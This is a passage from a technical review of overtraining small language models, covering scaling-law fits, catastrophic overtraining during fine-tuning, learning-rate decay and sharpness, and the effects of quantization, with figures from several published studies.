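| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 2026 | 3 billion | 28 trillion | 9,300 | 470 |
| MNN-Pocket-0.3B | 2026 | 0.3 billion | 4.1 trillion | 14,000 | 680 |

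Meta trained Llama 2 7B on about 290 tokens per parameter, which is about 14 times the recommended ratio. Roberts and colleagues mistakenly write that it was about 290 times that ratio, and they make the same error in their multiples for Google's Gemma models.

Meta explains in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it trained the smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than is compute-optimal because they then perform better than compute-optimal models "at the same inference budget". Improving performance at a fixed inference budget is a different goal from the one in the lifetime-cost formula. Once a developer has settled on an 8B model, training it on more tokens can improve it without raising the cost of serving it.

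By the corrected formula, training an 8B model on 15 trillion tokens minimizes total compute only if the model will serve about 190 trillion tokens. At Sardana and colleagues' dollar prices, it costs the least only if the model will serve about 14 trillion. Both figures are extrapolated far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, but they suggest that compute savings alone don't explain the highest ratios in the table.

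For the smallest models, the limit is often the device they run on. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for phones and tablets that takes up 173 megabytes when compressed and can generate up to 466 tokens a second on an iPad Pro. Such a model works offline and keeps the user's data on the device. A larger model with the same loss could not replace it if it did not fit in the device's memory, however little it cost to train.

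Developers still use the compute-optimal ratio for their largest models. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 per parameter. That is nearly twice the rule of thumb of about 20, but it is close to the optimum Meta estimated from scaling experiments on its own data, which was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for the same compute budget. Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 models well past their compute-optimal token counts, and used the 405B model to improve them after their main training.

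Tokens per parameter is also a less clear measure for some newer designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the network's many parallel parts. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes two larger models and Trinity Nano, which has 6 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion for each token. Trinity Nano was trained on 10 trillion tokens, or about 1,700 per parameter if all its parameters are counted and 10,000 if only those used for each token are. The parameters used for each token determine the compute per token, while the total determines the memory, so neither count gives the whole cost of running the model.

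*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a model that passes each token through the same layers twice, so it needs roughly twice the compute per token that its parameter count suggests. The 3 billion in its name also leaves out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Including the table, the model has about 4 billion parameters and 7,000 training tokens per parameter. Its predecessor, described in *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025), passed each token through its layers only once. The newer model scores 63.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 47.6 for the older one. The developers also changed the design and the data mix when they added five trillion training tokens, so the gain can't be credited to longer training alone.

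Better data can replace a large amount of training text. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 949 million parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens, 11.7 per cent of the 36 trillion they report for Qwen3. They measured how much each source of text helped with code, mathematics and general knowledge, then sampled the more useful sources more often. Their model matched or beat Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning benchmarks. Before fine-tuning, it solved 46.3 per cent of the problems in the HumanEval programming benchmark, against 30.5 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B.

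MobileLLM-R1 is more than 50 per cent larger than Qwen3-0.6B, which has 596 million parameters, so its size may explain part of its success. Even so, its main training run took only about a fifth as much compute. It has no size advantage over SmolLM2 1.7B, which is larger and was trained on more than twice as many tokens. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the same reasoning examples, MobileLLM-R1 scored 68.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and SmolLM2 scored 50.5 per cent. MobileLLM-R1 was itself trained on about 4,400 tokens per parameter, far above the Chinchilla ratio, so its results support choosing training text carefully but not returning to short training runs.

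## What very long training does to a small model

The cost argument for small models assumes that their loss keeps falling at a predictable rate, however long they train. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula for loss almost entirely to runs below 100 tokens per parameter, but developers now train on thousands or tens of thousands. The argument also assumes that the benefit of a lower loss remains after the main training, when developers fine-tune most models and often store their parameters in fewer bits.

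### Loss at thousands of tokens per parameter

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on web text and code to see whether the loss eventually levels off. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and training length, and no run repeated any text. They used the highest ratio of tokens to parameters only for the smallest size.

| Parameters | Longest run, tokens per parameter | Training tokens in that run |
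|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 10,000 | 1.5 trillion |
| 370 million | 1,000 | 370 billion |
| 750 million | 500 | 370 billion |
| 1.3 billion | 250 | 320 billion |
| 2.5 billion | 500 | 1.2 trillion |
| 6 billion | 20 | 120 billion |

The loss was still falling at the end of this range, including for the 150-million-parameter model at 10,000 tokens per parameter. Average scores on a large set of benchmarks rose as the loss fell. But all the models scored close to zero on arithmetic and logic problems, so those tests can't show whether long training helped.

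Very long training reduced the loss less than shorter runs would suggest. Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula first to their runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter and then to all 47 runs. For the 150-million-parameter model, the first fit predicts that the loss will fall by roughly 0.56 between 100 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the second predicts roughly 0.33. The fits differ mainly in the floor that the loss approaches, which is about 1.8 in the first and 2.6 in the second. Short runs end well above the floor, so they give little information about its height. Even the second fit matches the smallest model's longest runs poorly, and Sardana and colleagues suspect that the formula is not flexible enough to describe very small and larger models together.

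They also use their results to question the critical model size that de Vries proposed, which is about 30 per cent of the compute-optimal size. They interpret this as the size below which no amount of text lets a model match a compute-optimal one, and they see no evidence for it because the loss never levelled off. But a loss can keep falling forever and still stay above a given target, as the Chinchilla formula predicts for models below about 15 per cent of the compute-optimal size. The 47 runs are therefore evidence that more text keeps helping, at least up to the ratios tested, but not evidence against the zone of sharply diminishing returns that de Vries himself described.

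The loss of an overtrained model is also predictable from much cheaper runs. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter, on three collections of web text. They assumed that the two exponents in the Chinchilla formula are equal and rewrote it in terms of training compute C and the ratio M = D/N:

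L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) × C^−η

Here η is half the original exponent, and a and b are constants. As compute grows, the part of the loss above E shrinks at the same rate for every fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Overtraining multiplies that part by a constant. With exponents close to the corrected values, training at 640 tokens per parameter instead of the optimal 20 makes it about 20 per cent larger for the same compute, whatever the budget.

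Gadre and colleagues fitted this formula to five small runs, only one of which was overtrained. The fitted formula predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7 per cent, although that run took 300 times as much compute as the five together. The error was about 0.02, whereas the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that extending such a run from 28 billion tokens to 900 billion lowers the loss by about 0.2. After adding one more run to the fit, they predicted the model's average error rate on 17 benchmarks to within 3.6 per cent. Individual benchmarks were much harder to predict. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the predicted error rate on HellaSwag was off by 26 to 82 per cent, depending on the training text.

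These results are compatible with the bias that Sardana and colleagues found, because Gadre and colleagues included a run at 320 tokens per parameter in their fit and extrapolated only to 640, while the biased fit included no long runs and was extrapolated to 10,000.

Meta reported in 2024 that a larger model, Llama 3 8B, was still improving log-linearly after training on up to 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. Log-linear improvement means that each doubling of the training text brings the same gain. If going from one trillion tokens to two trillion raises a score by one point, the next point takes another two trillion and the one after that takes four trillion. The 8B model went through about six and a half doublings between its compute-optimal count of 160 billion tokens and 15 trillion, and the last doubling used half of all the text.

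The Chinchilla formula predicts less improvement, because the gain from each doubling of the training text also shrinks. For an 8B model, doubling the text lowers the predicted loss by about 0.037 at 160 billion tokens but by only 0.007 at 15 trillion. Over a few doublings, this pattern is hard to distinguish from log-linear improvement, which can't continue indefinitely because the loss has a floor.

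### Fine-tuning an overtrained model

After the main training, called pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on a smaller and narrower set of examples. Instruction tuning, for instance, uses sample requests and answers to turn a model that continues text into an assistant. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that extra pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining.

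Springer and colleagues' main example is OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints, copies saved at intervals during training. They fine-tuned a series of these checkpoints to follow instructions, using the same conversations for all of them and the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better on every benchmark. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the one at 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of the training text brought no benefit for this purpose.

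The effect depends on the task. Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about images. With longer pretraining, performance on images kept improving, but scores on some text benchmarks fell.

A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. The larger model may not have trained long enough relative to its size, so its result doesn't show that larger models avoid the decline.

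The OLMo checkpoints also came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had both seen more text and had a lower learning rate. To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its loss. At first the benefit of more text outweighed this added damage, but beyond a certain length, more training made the noisy model worse.

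Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Choosing the best learning rate for each model helped in some cases but not all. Very long pretraining eventually made the 30-million-parameter models worse at two of the six fine-tuning tasks. It also made them worse at predicting ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of the six, which indicates that they had lost some of what they learned in pretraining.

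Springer and colleagues also show how this can happen in a simple mathematical model, a two-layer linear network that learns a d × d matrix. Training picks up the matrix's components one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a component of strength σ removes an error of σ². If noise of variance γ² then disturbs every parameter, the new component also adds an expected error of 2dγ²σ. The net change in the loss is

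(2dγ² − σ) × σ

Learning a strong component helps, but once σ falls below 2dγ², learning each further component does more harm than good once the noise is added. The proof covers linear networks, so it shows only that the effect is possible in principle. In practice, the heavily overtrained models of Roberts and colleagues kept their advantage after fine-tuning, although the best amount of overtraining was somewhat smaller.

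### Learning-rate decay as a cause

Later work traces much of this sensitivity to learning-rate decay. The link is sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss curves upwards around the model's parameters. If fine-tuning changes the parameters by Δ, the loss on the original text rises by roughly

½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The same change to the parameters therefore does more damage when the loss curves more steeply.

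The learning rate limits how sharply the loss can curve around the point where a model settles. In the simplest case, where the loss has constant curvature λ in some direction, one training step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the model can't settle there. Lowering the learning rate raises this limit, so the model can settle into sharper minima.

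Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured sharpness in the published checkpoints of five models. Two of these, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, were trained at a constant learning rate that was lowered only near the end. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply when the decay began. In SmolLM3, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't strictly prove that the decay is the cause.

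Their simplest remedy is to fine-tune with a lower learning rate, which requires no change to pretraining. In four 1-billion-parameter models, this preserved more of the original abilities at the same loss on the fine-tuning examples. They recommend the lowest rate that doesn't harm performance on the new task, but they did not measure how well their fine-tuned models did on new examples of that task, so it is unclear how much a lower rate would hurt performance on them.

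In the controlled runs by Springer and colleagues, longer runs were more sensitive even though every run ended at a learning rate of zero, so learning-rate decay doesn't obviously explain the difference. A cosine schedule stretched over a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, which may explain it. Training length itself may also have a real but smaller effect.

A more drastic remedy is to leave out learning rate decay. In *PRE-TRAINING LLM WITHOUT LEARNING RATE DECAY ENHANCES SUPERVISED FINE-TUNING*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared a constant learning rate with several kinds of decay. The table gives the differences between the constant rate and the best result with decay. Mid-training is an extra training stage on selected, higher-quality text.

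| Model and training | Loss before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| 1B with mid-training | +0.062 | +0.8 |
| 8B with mid-training | +0.102 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens with mid-training | +0.055 | +1.4 |

All six differences are gains, though some are small enough to be noise. But the increase in loss, 0.048, is considerable. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 1-billion-parameter model's loss would be that much higher if it trained on about 450 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Anyone who uses the model without fine-tuning would therefore lose much of the benefit of the long training run.

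The results of Yano and colleagues don't show whether a constant learning rate prevents the decline that Springer and colleagues found. Yano's team pretrained for at most 2 trillion tokens, and OLMo-1B began to get worse at 2.5 trillion.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, keep the decay and change how the model is updated. Their method, sharpness-aware minimisation, first moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the adjustment at that point, and applies it to the original parameters. This favours regions where the loss stays low even when the parameters change a little. Each update takes about twice the usual compute because the method calculates two adjustments instead of one.

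Watts and colleagues trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter, and then fine-tuned them on program code. At the same fine-tuning loss, the loss on the original text rose by 0.5 for models pretrained with the usual method and by 0.1 for those pretrained with a sharpness-aware method. The advantage of the sharpness-aware method grew with the length of pretraining. It remained when the models compared had the same loss before fine-tuning, so slower training alone doesn't explain it.

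To limit the extra compute, they also tried the method only during the final decay. They took an OLMo-2-1B model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and used sharpness-aware updates for a last 50 billion, which adds only about 1 per cent to the total compute. Before fine-tuning, it scored 42.9 on average, against 43.2 for the standard version, a much smaller drop than from leaving out the decay. It lost 31 per cent less of its benchmark performance than the standard version after fine-tuning on mathematics problems and 35 per cent less after instruction tuning, but there was no improvement after fine-tuning on texts about music. The evidence at this size comes from one model and one length of pretraining.

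### Storing the parameters in fewer bits

Quantization means storing each parameter in fewer bits, typically 4 instead of the usual 16, which cuts a model's memory use to about a quarter. Small models often depend on it. For example, MNN-Pocket-0.3B, the model for phones and tablets, uses about five bits per parameter when compressed. Rounding changes every parameter slightly, so a model that is more sensitive to parameter changes should lose more performance from quantization, as it does from fine-tuning.

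Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then quantized them. Quantization increased the loss more in models trained on more text and less in larger models, roughly as a power of the number of tokens per parameter. The increase also grew exponentially as they used fewer bits. For the most overtrained models at low precision, it grew faster than the benefit of more text, so longer training made the quantized model worse.

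*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same trend in more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints of open Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In the formula fitted to these checkpoints, doubling the number of training tokens increases the damage from quantization by about 44 per cent, while doubling the number of parameters reduces it by only about 15 per cent. Extrapolated to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula predicts that 4-bit storage will raise the loss by more than 0.4. That is over twice the largest reduction in loss that, by the Chinchilla formula, such a model could get from training past its compute-optimal token count.

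Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that both studies confuse the effect of more text with that of the learning-rate schedule. They tracked quantization error during the training of six open model families, which had up to 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, the error rose quickly at the start, then stayed roughly constant until about 10 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter. It rose sharply only when the learning rate began to fall.

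Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then tested this by training a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and branching off separate decays at points from 12 to 82 billion tokens, with the longest run ending at 100 billion. After the decay, all versions had a similar quantization error, despite the large differences in training length. They also repeated part of the experiment by Kumar and colleagues. With the original cosine schedule, the damage from quantization again grew with the amount of training text. With a constant rate and a short decay, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter one. Most of the reported damage therefore seems to come from the schedule.

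A developer can reduce the damage from quantization without shortening the run. In the same experiments, tripling the peak learning rate gave a similar loss at full precision and a smaller error after quantization. A developer can also keep the learning rate constant and average the parameters of several late checkpoints, which reduces some of the noise that learning-rate decay would remove. At full precision, the averaged 160-million-parameter model had a higher loss than the versions trained with decay, but after quantization to 3 bits it had a lower loss than any of them. The sharpness-aware updates of Watts and colleagues also reduced OLMo-2-1B's drop in benchmark performance under 4-bit quantization by 40 per cent.
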